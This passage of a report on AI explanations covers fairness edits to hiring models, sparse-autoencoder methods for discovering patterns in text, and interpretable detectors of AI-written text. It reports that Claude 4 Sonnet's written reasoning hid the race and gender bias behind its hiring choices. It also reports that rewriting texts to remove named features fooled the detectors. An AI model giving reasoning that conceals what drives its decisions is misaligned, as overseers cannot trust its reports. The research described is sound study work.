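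One of the fairness methods replaced names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones. It worked very well on an artificial training set in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. Brandl and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Without a fairness method, RoBERTa scored 0 out of 100 on male nurses and 14.8 on female surgeons. With neutral words, it scored 61.5 and 69.1. The other fairness methods tested on this set all scored 0 on male nurses.

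On the ordinary biographies, a classifier trained to recover gender from the model's internal numbers was right 65.4% of the time with neutral words, down from 93.2%. Yet the difference between the model's F1 scores for men and women grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points. This increase could be due to chance, because the 1,000 test biographies included only about 19 male nurses and 24 female surgeons if they had the same mix as the training data. But it doesn't support the idea that removing information about gender automatically makes performance more equal.

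Brandl and colleagues judged the explanations with a deletion test of faithfulness and by checking how many of the words that people had marked as relevant also appeared in the model's explanation. The fairest method halved the gap between men and women to 1.0 point, but the share of marked words that appeared in the explanations fell from 52.0% to 49.4%. On a second dataset, of human-rights cases, the share of marked paragraphs that appeared in the explanations rose from 48.8% to 57.1% with one of the methods that select parts of the text, but the gap between cases against Eastern European states and other cases grew from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

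Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explanation quality are independent. Eight methods and two collections of text are too few to rule out a connection, but the results show that an employer can't use one in place of the other.

### Erasing a direction from a representation

Developers can edit the numbers that a model uses to represent a text, rather than delete words from the text itself. A real model uses thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry.

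Suppose women's applications average (1, 1) and men's average (5, 4). The men's average is 4 to the right of the women's and 3 above it, a distance of 5, so the direction from the women's average to the men's is (4/5, 3/5) = (0.8, 0.6). An application's position along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The women's average is at 1.4, the men's is at 6.4, and the midpoint is at 3.9.

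Erasing the direction means moving every application along it until its position is 3.9. An application at (3, 5) has the position 2.4 + 3.0 = 5.4, which is 1.5 too far, so it moves to

(3, 5) − 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 4.1).

The women's average moves forward by 2.5 and the men's moves back by 2.5, so both end up at (3, 2.5). Differences at right angles to the direction do not change.

A linear score multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. After the edit, every linear score has the same average for women and men. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, both groups average 8.5.

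Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at predicting the erased attribute if and only if the groups have equal averages. Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average change to the representation. With two groups, it also moves each application parallel to the line between the averages, but it calculates how far using the way the numbers in the representation vary together.

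The guarantee has three limits. It covers only the data used to calculate the averages, so a linear classifier may still find some information about sex in new applications. It also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which include most neural networks. Suppose a model represents each application by one number: 3 for every man, 1 for half the women and 5 for the other half. Both groups average 3, so LEACE would change nothing, but the rule "anyone who is not at 3 is a woman" would identify everyone's sex correctly. Finally, equal averages do not ensure equal selection rates. If the employer in this example invites everyone above 4, it invites half the women and none of the men.

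Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on BERT's representations of the biographies. Before the edit, the rate at which a classifier correctly identified an occupation typically differed by 19.8 percentage points between men and women. The edit reduced this gap to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 15.8 points.

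This result is consistent with the guarantee, even though the retrained classifier was linear. LEACE makes the averages of men and women equal across all occupations together, while the gap compares men and women within one occupation. He and colleagues propose a variant that makes the averages equal within each label instead. On chest X-rays, it kept more of the information needed for the diagnosis than LEACE did, but they tested it only on images.

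An employer using this variant would have to decide which labels to trust. If it used recruiters' past decisions, the variant would make invited women look like invited men and rejected women look like rejected men. If recruiters had wrongly rejected many good women, the edit would leave that bias in place. Both methods also require the employer to know the sex of each person in the data used to calculate the edit, which the law may restrict.

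### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

LEACE requires someone to name the attribute in advance and label the data with it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried a method that relies on human judgment instead. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could do equally well on this data by learning gender or profession.

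They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's internal numbers into features, and found 67 that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote words associated with women. They then switched off those 55. The table gives the results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

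| Classifier | Correct profession | Correct profession, worst group | Output matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After the edit and retraining on the same one-sided biographies, the classifier was almost as good as one that had seen male nurses and female professors during training. The features were useful because people could understand them. Marks and colleagues gave up on editing the model's individual neurons because they could interpret almost none.

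This is one of the clearest cases in which an explanation led directly to a repair, but it was also an easy one. The language model, Pythia-70M, is tiny by current standards, and the task had only two professions. Marks and colleagues say that the method works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they had created the problem and knew that the signal was gender. An employer's reviewers might not recognise a feature for softball as a gender signal. They would also have to decide what to do with a feature for management experience, which is both a proxy for gender and a qualification.

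### Realistic prompts for hiring models

Many employers would prompt a general language model rather than train their own classifier. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied this case in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models the same résumé with different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

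With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested had gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. They then added information a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The bias always favoured Black candidates over white ones, and a similar but generally smaller bias favoured women. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference.

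Asking the commercial models to reason first made the gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé under two names, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" and described her government and military skills as transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

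Removing names would not solve the problem, because models also responded to colleges. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks used a version of the edit in the two-number example. They calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial texts, rescaled them, and moved the models' internal numbers to the midpoint along these directions at every layer and every word. This brought all the measured gaps below 2.5 points, where the written instructions had failed. It also reduced the bias from college names, although the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This is good evidence that the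 models had treated the colleges as signs of race, not just as better or worse schools.

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's increase. Even with a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size, the favoured group's rate before the edit would have been 59.5%, still below the overall rate of 67.0% after it. The edit seems to have made Gemma more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would have to recheck the model's standards after applying it.

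There is little independent evidence on the method. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Later hiring studies have mostly measured bias in models' outputs without editing the models' internals, so they can't confirm or refute the result.

### Disagreement about who benefits

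*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models by showing them real job adverts with one candidate at a time, asking whether to invite the candidate, and comparing the answers for pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited candidates with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the newer models significantly favoured white or male candidates. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. So the bias towards Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found is common among newer models, but not inevitable.

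The wording of a job advert can have the opposite effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small models invented adverts and candidates who differed only in their stated gender or race. Assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and cooperative language partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. In the main gender comparison, the job titles changed along with the wording, for instance from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adjectives.

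The result can also depend on what the employer asks the model for. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. This is compatible with the findings on interviews, since a model could select women for interviews more often and still give them lower salary estimates.

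Keita and colleagues also separated explicit signals from indirect ones on 300 of the résumés. With the same descriptive wording, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of eight combinations of model and role. Wording typical of descriptions of men, rather than women, raised it in all eight. An employer that removed names and pronouns would therefore have left part of the gap.

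But some of this wording may describe a different job. In one example, the candidate was a "technical lead" in the male version and a "people manager" in the female version. Employers may pay those roles differently regardless of gender, so part of the effect could come from an apparent qualification. One could separate the two effects by giving each description to both a man and a woman and comparing the estimates, then checking what employers pay for the two roles.

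## Discovering patterns people had not seen

An employer that looks for gender signals in applications knows roughly what to look for. Suppose it instead keeps the applications of everyone it hired, records who was doing the job well two years later, and asks what in the texts predicted this. It can't start from a list of words, because it is trying to find out which words belong on the list.

When a model helps find an answer, someone may say that it detected a pattern "invisible to humans", a claim that can mean very different things.

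### Overlooked, unforeseen and imperceptible patterns

An overlooked pattern is one that anybody could have found if they had looked. For example, if people who attached a covering letter did better, someone with a spreadsheet could have found this in an afternoon.

An unforeseen pattern is one nobody would have thought to check, although it is obvious once somebody points it out. For example, the best employees may have written about a mistake they made and what they did about it. A recruiter who knows this pattern can find such passages without software.

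An imperceptible pattern is one that people can't see even when they know what it is. Suppose "of" makes up 2.6% of the words in good employees' applications and 2.4% in the others. In a 300-word application, that is a difference of about half a word. No recruiter will notice it in a single application, but a computer can measure it across thousands.

To show that a pattern was unforeseen, researchers should ask experts beforehand what patterns they expect. Showing that it is imperceptible requires telling people what the pattern is and finding that they still can't recognise it.

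### The world, the data set and the model

Suppose the employer finds that "managed" goes with poor performance among the people it hired. The pattern might hold for applicants in general, or it might result from how the employer chose whom to hire. The old screening model gave higher scores to applications containing the word, so people who used it could be hired with otherwise weaker applications. Among the people hired, "managed" would then predict worse performance even if it were unrelated to performance among applicants in general.

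The pattern could also exist only in the model. A network trained to predict performance may lower its estimate when a text contains "managed", even though performance doesn't vary with the word.

A developer's debugging edits can reveal that a model relies on a pattern, but they don't measure performance. Counting real outcomes shows whether the pattern exists in the data. Only an experiment, or new data that arose differently, can show whether it holds more widely.

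### From texts to named hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs that works with the recorded outcomes directly, so there is no separate classifier to explain. It has five steps:

1. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each embedding as a few active features out of roughly a thousand.
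3. A statistical procedure selects the 20 features that together best predict the outcome.
4. A language model reads texts that activate a selected feature and gives the feature a name, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".
5. Another language model marks which new texts fit each name, and the researchers test whether these marks predict the outcome.

The autoencoder in step 2 computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₀) + b₁)) and ê = W₂z + b₂,

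where e is the embedding, z holds the features, ê is the embedding rebuilt from them, and training sets the W's and b's. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With k = 2, the values 0.2, 1.5, −0.4 and 0.9 become 0, 1.5, 0 and 0.9. The loss is the squared distance between the original and the copy:

loss = ‖e − ê‖².

If a two-number embedding (3, 1) is reconstructed as (2.8, 1.1), the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Movva and colleagues add a second term that discourages permanently inactive features. Instead of fixing k, some other autoencoders penalize every active feature by adding λ Σ|z| to the loss.

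This loss does not include the outcome. Each text contains only a few of the collection's ideas, so a feature is most useful for rebuilding texts if it stands for one recurring idea. Features therefore tend to be easy to name.

Step 3 uses the Lasso, which fits a weight β for each feature by minimising the average squared prediction error plus λ Σ|β|. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, and Movva and colleagues adjust λ until 20 nonzero weights remain. For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace the squared error with the usual loss for classifiers.

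In step 4, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate the feature strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and generates three possible names for the feature. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then applies each name to 200 more texts. The method keeps the name that best separates strong from weak activation.

Step 5 tests the name and not the feature, which matters because the name is what people will read and repeat. Movva and colleagues prove a result that connects the two. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

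S(name) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(p, q).

Precision is how often the feature is active when the named concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. The shares of texts without the concept and without the feature are p and q. Suppose a feature has S = 0.30, precision of 90% and recall of 85%, and that p and q are both 95%. The subtracted term is 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.16, so the named concept must have an S of at least 0.14. If precision were 60%, the term would be 0.42, and the result would no longer guarantee that the concept's S is above zero.

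In practice, the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. The names had an average F1 of 0.84, which implies subtracting at least about 0.16, and only one of the 15 significant headline concepts had an S above 0.16. The evidence for the hypotheses comes from the test on new texts.

### Headlines and speeches in Congress

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website famous for attention-grabbing articles. It had shown randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues compared the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates for each article to find what distinguished them, and set aside 4,400 pairs for the final test. They also used restaurant reviews with star ratings and speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress, labelled by the speaker's party.

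Four methods each produced 20 hypotheses per data set. A hypothesis counted if it was significant on new texts when tested together with the method's other 19. Significance required a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, to allow for the 20 tests.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam (trains a small network on the outcome and names its units) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
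| BERTopic (groups texts by topic) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for hypotheses) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs has a smaller lead when all 20 hypotheses are used together to predict the outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 for headlines, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for the other methods, and 0.70 for speeches, compared with 0.64 to 0.68. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, though partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating.

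These are some of the concepts that HypotheSAEs found.

| Named concept | Difference in outcome |
|---|---|
| Headline mentions photography or images | +0.26 (more clicks) |
| Headline refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| Headline asks the reader a question | −0.12 (fewer clicks) |
| Headline mentions actions that benefit a community | −0.16 |
| Speech contains "I ask unanimous consent" | +0.30 (Republican) |
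| Speech discusses illegal immigration | +0.15 |
| Speech criticises tax breaks for the wealthy | −0.44 (Democratic) |

Since Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, differences in clicks reflect the headlines rather than the visitors. But two headlines usually differ in several ways at once, so an apparent effect of mentioning photography may come from another difference between them. To isolate the effect of mentioning photography, researchers would have to run a new experiment with pairs of headlines that differ only in that mention.

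The pattern for the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" looks specific to this data set. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2005–07, and members of the majority usually manage the day's business, which involves many procedural requests. Under a Democratic majority, the phrase might well be associated with Democrats instead. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to such cases by letting the researcher hold other variables fixed. This can also reveal patterns that cancel out overall because they run in opposite directions in different periods or policy areas.

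The link between surprise and clicks is hardly an unseen pattern, but Movva and colleagues show that earlier research had missed a good deal. A well-known study of Congress had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with a score of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised the score to 0.74. The hypotheses can also be clearer than the phrases. A phrase such as "oil companies" doesn't show what the speaker thinks of them, whereas the corresponding hypothesis is that Democrats criticise them.

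The patterns were overlooked or unforeseen. None can be imperceptible, because a language model had to recognise each concept from a short description, and the method discards whatever it can't describe. We can't tell how many were unforeseen, because nobody asked political scientists or headline writers to predict them beforehand.

### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders had a bad reputation by the time these results appeared at a conference in July 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's internal numbers, even when examples were few or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simpler methods that detected them better, including asking a language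 model. Prompting and further training were also both better than strengthening a feature at making a model talk about a given concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to this research by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these failures all occur in tasks where somebody supplies the concept at the start. There are good direct methods for known concepts, and an autoencoder is at a disadvantage because its features are an imperfect copy of the model's numbers and can't hold more information than the original. In discovery, the researcher doesn't yet know the concept and needs a list of candidates short enough to search and precise enough to be informative.

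They add that mistakes do less harm in discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines about surprise detects surprise poorly, but it can still lead a researcher to consider surprise. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise directly and no longer needs the feature.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't identify it beforehand as the answer to the question. Even a familiar concept, such as surprise, can be unknown in this sense. In this report's terms, they claim to find unforeseen patterns, and nothing in their argument suggests that autoencoders find imperceptible ones.

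Their distinction is a good rough guide, but the main evidence for its positive half comes from their own method. The most useful evidence is a test in which Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with three alternatives in turn and left everything else unchanged. The best alternative produced 30 significant hypotheses instead of 45, and its names matched the underlying units less well, with an F1 of 0.64 instead of 0.84. Autoencoders therefore help considerably, but a method without one still finds many significant hypotheses. Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches, and judged 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs helpful.

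### Unstable features and misleading names

If the employer trained a second autoencoder on the same applications, it would get a somewhat different list of features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two large autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values shared about 30% of their features.

If "describes a mistake" predicts performance in new applications, the finding holds even if another autoencoder would have missed it. But one run can't show that there was nothing else to find, and a researcher could train several autoencoders and report only the one whose results they like best.

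Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, reduces the second danger by using a public autoencoder that others trained on different text. Its features are fixed before the researcher sees any data, and anyone can repeat the analysis. He also cites evidence that different autoencoders learn partly similar features. A researcher could still repeat the analysis with two or three of them to see which findings recur.

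Wrong feature names are a more serious problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, a language model will probably name the feature "the word Tom", and the name will pass every test on that data. In an informal check, about half of the paper's feature names were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

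Carlson tests each name on texts that were not used to choose it. A language model uses the name to predict which texts activate the feature, and Carlson considers the name good if more than 75% of the predictions are correct. This threshold is too easy to meet for rare features. If a feature is active in 4% of texts, a useless name that leads the model to answer "no" every time will score 96%. Precision and recall would reveal this problem, and Carlson explains how to calculate both, but he reports accuracy in his applications.

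### Thousands of tests at once

Anyone who tests enough concepts will find some that seem to matter only by chance. Carlson gives an example in which an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if the researcher detects all 100, testing the rest at the usual 5% level adds 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false discoveries, so 83% of the findings are wrong.

HypotheSAEs limits the number of tests by choosing 20 candidates on one part of the data and testing only those on another. Carlson prefers to test every concept, because early selection may discard something important and gives the researcher another choice to manipulate. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 5,420 concepts, a p-value would have to be below about 0.00001, and many real effects would miss that cutoff.

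Carlson relaxes the goal. Instead of a 5% chance of making any false discovery, he accepts a 5% chance of making k or more, typically with k = 5. To find the cutoff, he simulates what chance alone would produce. For each concept j he calculates

Bⱼ = (1/√n) Σᵢ ξᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ),

where xᵢⱼ is person i's contribution to the estimated effect on concept j, x̄ⱼ is the average contribution and ξᵢ is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Each person gets one random number for all concepts, which preserves the way concepts occur together. He notes the fifth-largest |Bⱼ|, repeats the simulation many times, and takes the value that this fifth-largest number exceeds in only 5% of the runs. Concepts whose real effects pass this cutoff count as discoveries. The procedure can then recalculate the cutoff for the remaining concepts and look again.

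Carlson proves that this works in large samples even when there are far more concepts than people, as long as k stays small. He applied it to experiments in which people answered an open-ended question.

| What the treated group received | Answers | Concepts tested | Discoveries, k = 5 | Discoveries, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 162 | 106 |
| A news article on inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 17 | 3 |
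| A hint that someone had read an article before taking a political stand | 879 | 4,697 | 15 | 5 |

With k = 5, the researcher can be fairly confident that no more than four of the 17 discoveries in the second row are false, but can't tell which ones. Carlson also shows how to limit the share of false discoveries. In the first row, up to four of 162 may be false. The researcher could add the 13 concepts that came closest to the cutoff. Even if all 13 were false, that would make 17 false discoveries out of 175, which is still under 10%.

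In the first experiment, the expert blamed inflation on demand that had built up during the pandemic. The economists who ran it coded the answers by hand for 16 explanations and found that reading the expert's account raised mentions of pent-up demand by 38 percentage points. Carlson's analysis found an increase of nearly the same size without hand coding. It also found effects that the 16 codes had missed, such as more words about greed and more references to President Biden taking office. Because participants were randomly assigned to read the expert's account, these are effects of reading it rather than accidents of the data set. But many of the 162 discoveries are near-duplicates about demand or spending, so there are far fewer separate findings.

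Carlson names each feature after testing it, so his 5% guarantee covers the feature but not its name. A misleading name can therefore make the reported finding false even when the feature's effect is real. HypotheSAEs doesn't have this gap. Carlson's method could close it by having a language model mark new texts using only the name, then testing the effect again.

### People and language models as sources of hypotheses

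The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan set out an influential procedure for discovering unseen patterns in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), using photographs instead of text. They trained a network to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. They then generated artificial faces that the network rated differently and asked people to describe how the faces differed. People mentioned how well-groomed and how full the faces were. Other people then rated real mug shots for these traits, and their ratings helped predict the judges' decisions.

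The last step is necessary because the artificial faces show only what the network responds to. Ludwig and Mullainathan also have better evidence than Movva and colleagues that the patterns were unforeseen, because they checked and found that neither laypeople nor experts already knew of them, even tacitly. Their procedure is slower, though. It yields a few hypotheses at a time, and Carlson objects that it leaves researchers to choose which ones to test. Lecture slides from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, nonetheless group it with HypotheSAEs. In both, AI helps discover what to measure, and economists then study it with their usual methods.

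The simplest alternative is to show a language model some labelled texts and ask what distinguishes them. HypoGeniC does this repeatedly, tracks which hypotheses predict well, and uses the texts they get wrong to prompt new ones. The model processes only a few texts at a time, so it can miss a difference that shows up only across thousands. It may also rely on associations learned in training instead of the texts. One of HypoGeniC's three significant hypotheses about headlines was "poses a rhetorical question that may disengage the reader", which includes a guess about the outcome.

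Movva and colleagues' comparison probably understates what this approach can do now, because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models can read far more text at once. The autoencoder is still cheaper on large collections. Analysing the speeches cost $1.29 with HypotheSAEs and $11.02 with HypoGeniC, which read only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches. Hypotheses from both methods go through the same final test, so a researcher can pool them and correct for the larger number of tests.

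### A discovery in DNA

DNA and protein sequences are a more promising place to look for patterns people can't see, because nobody reads them fluently. Peng and colleagues mention autoencoder features that predict how well a protein withstands heat. These are still hypotheses, which a laboratory would have to test by making altered proteins and heating them.

Avsec and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained a neural network called BPNet to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA in mouse stem cells. They used feature attribution, with letters of DNA in place of words, to find the short sequences on which the predictions depended. They found that one protein, Nanog, prefers sites spaced roughly every ten and a half letters, which matches the turns of the double helix, and that one protein often helps another attach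 more than the other helps it. The team confirmed this unequal help by changing single letters of the DNA in living cells and measuring the effect.

The experiment shows that the pattern exists in the cells, not just in the network or its training data. It is less clear whether the pattern was imperceptible, because a biologist who knows the spacing rule could easily see it in a chart of thousands of sites, though not by reading one stretch of DNA.

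### What gives AI-written text away

AI-text detection looks like a good place to find an imperceptible pattern in ordinary language, since a detector may be confident about a text that seems unremarkable to a reader. But many of the signs turn out to be plain once somebody names them. Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which chance decided which professionals could use ChatGPT to write a company email. Access made them much more likely to write "I hope this email finds you well". This is a habit of the model that passed into people's emails. (The analysis covered only 138 emails, few for a method whose guarantee depends on large samples.)

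*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used features to compare the outputs of chat models. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used tables more often than a version of Qwen3, by 38 percentage points. Its answers also contained garbled symbols more often, by 35 points, which could come from the model itself or from an error in saving the answers.

Dugan and colleagues built whole detectors from named features. They took a language model, Gemma 2 2B, applied sparse autoencoders to its internal numbers, named the features with another model and discarded those with poor names. A simple formula then added up the remaining features, much as the invented screening model adds up words. On reviews of scientific papers, the strongest features included these:

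| Named feature | Human reviews containing it | AI reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See" used to point the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

A conference organiser could use this table to start spotting AI reviews the same day. These patterns are at most unforeseen, and some may not apply to AI text in general. Every detector the team trained on the reviews was almost perfect, even one that only counted features of grammar and punctuation. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the collection makes the task artificially easy, and the last row of the table supports this suspicion. Language models do end sentences with a closing bracket, so a count of 30 suggests either that the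 feature's name is too broad or that something odd happened when the texts were prepared. Dugan and colleagues let whoever runs the detector decide which features it may use.

A second collection, with texts from 41 language models, allows a better test. If a detector relied heavily on patterns people can't describe, removing its poorly named features should make it worse. The table shows how many AI texts each detector caught in an unfamiliar test set when it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts.

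| Detector | All features | Well-named features only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained directly as a detector | 53% | not applicable |
| Ready-made autoencoders | 82% | 61% |
| Autoencoders adjusted to this kind of text | 89% | 89% |

With the adjusted autoencoders, the detector performed just as well without the features that lacked a good name. With the ready-made ones, it performed much worse, so some useful information was in features that the naming model couldn't describe well. A person might have described them better, so this is only weak evidence of a pattern that people can't perceive.

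Both autoencoder detectors beat the directly trained one, but the advantage may come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from the autoencoders. Dugan and colleagues didn't test a simple formula on the internal numbers of the unmodified Gemma, so their result may not contradict Peng and colleagues, even though "written by AI" is a known concept.

The best candidate for a pattern people can't perceive is how predictable a text is to a language model, which detectors such as Binoculars measure. Suppose a model's first guess for the next word is right for 60% of the words in AI texts and 52% in human ones. In a 400-word text, that means about 240 correct guesses instead of 208. If the guesses were independent, chance would typically move these counts by only about 10, so a computer could usually tell the texts apart. A reader who knows the rule still can't apply it, because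 nobody can tell which words a language model would have guessed.

People may still reach the same verdict in a different way. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. To show that a detector relies on something people cannot perceive, researchers would need texts that it classifies correctly but experienced readers misjudge, even when given the full list of named features. Dugan and colleagues did not test human readers, but they gave another language model the list of features active in each AI text and asked it to rewrite the text without them. After three rounds, the detectors classified 60% to 100% of the texts as human, depending on the detector and the collection, compared with at most 9% after a simple request to make the text sound more human.

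## Where the four purposes conflict

An explanation that helps a researcher find a new pattern may be useless to a rejected applicant. The table compares what each purpose requires of an explanation.

| Purpose | Audience | Predictions covered | Need for faithfulness | Acceptable length | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justify a prediction | The person affected, or a manager who must defend the decision | One | High, for the main factors | A few sentences | Changing a stated factor changes the score, and the factor is a good reason |
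| Debug the model | Developer | Thousands | Moderate, if the developer tests each suspicion | As long as necessary | The repaired model makes fewer mistakes on new texts |
| Control unlawful bias | Auditor, regulator or court | Thousands, sorted by group | High for group words and proxies | A report with counts | Group words stop changing scores, and selection rates move closer together |
| Discover patterns | Researcher | A whole collection | Low, if the pattern is real | A short name for each pattern, with evidence | The pattern holds in new data or an experiment |

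Suppose again that the employer invites applicants with at least a 60% chance, so it rejects the woman with 55%. The employer could tell her in a letter that "women's" lowered her score most, followed by "softball", and that without "women's" she would have had a 75% chance and been invited. The developer needs the word scores from thousands of applications, along with the sentences in which "managed" raised the score of someone who had never managed anyone. The auditor needs the invitation rates of men and women and the results of swapping "women's" for "men's". The researcher needs to know how well the people the employer hired did the job.

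One text can't serve all four purposes. The auditor's and the researcher's facts are mostly about other people, so they don't explain this applicant's score, and the employer shouldn't send them to her. The letter would also omit the developer's most important finding, that "managed" raised her score, because a rejection letter explains what lowered it. A developer who read only such letters could miss the fault.

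Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, call explanations "inside" when they are for AI experts and "outside" when they are for everyone else. Experts want to debug and validate a system. Outsiders want to know why an output happened and how it could have changed, and Gilpin and colleagues argue that the tools of the time didn't properly answer either question. That criticism is a little too strong, because counterfactuals do show how an output could have changed. But finding one requires running the model, which usually only the employer can do.

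Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a difference in interests between the people who give and receive an explanation matters more than a difference in expertise. In debugging and research, both want an informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation that the customer can't use against it.

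### Short reasons for applicants, details for developers

A short explanation doesn't show how far its statements apply. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares most explanation tools to simplified scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which work well for experts who know where the models fail.

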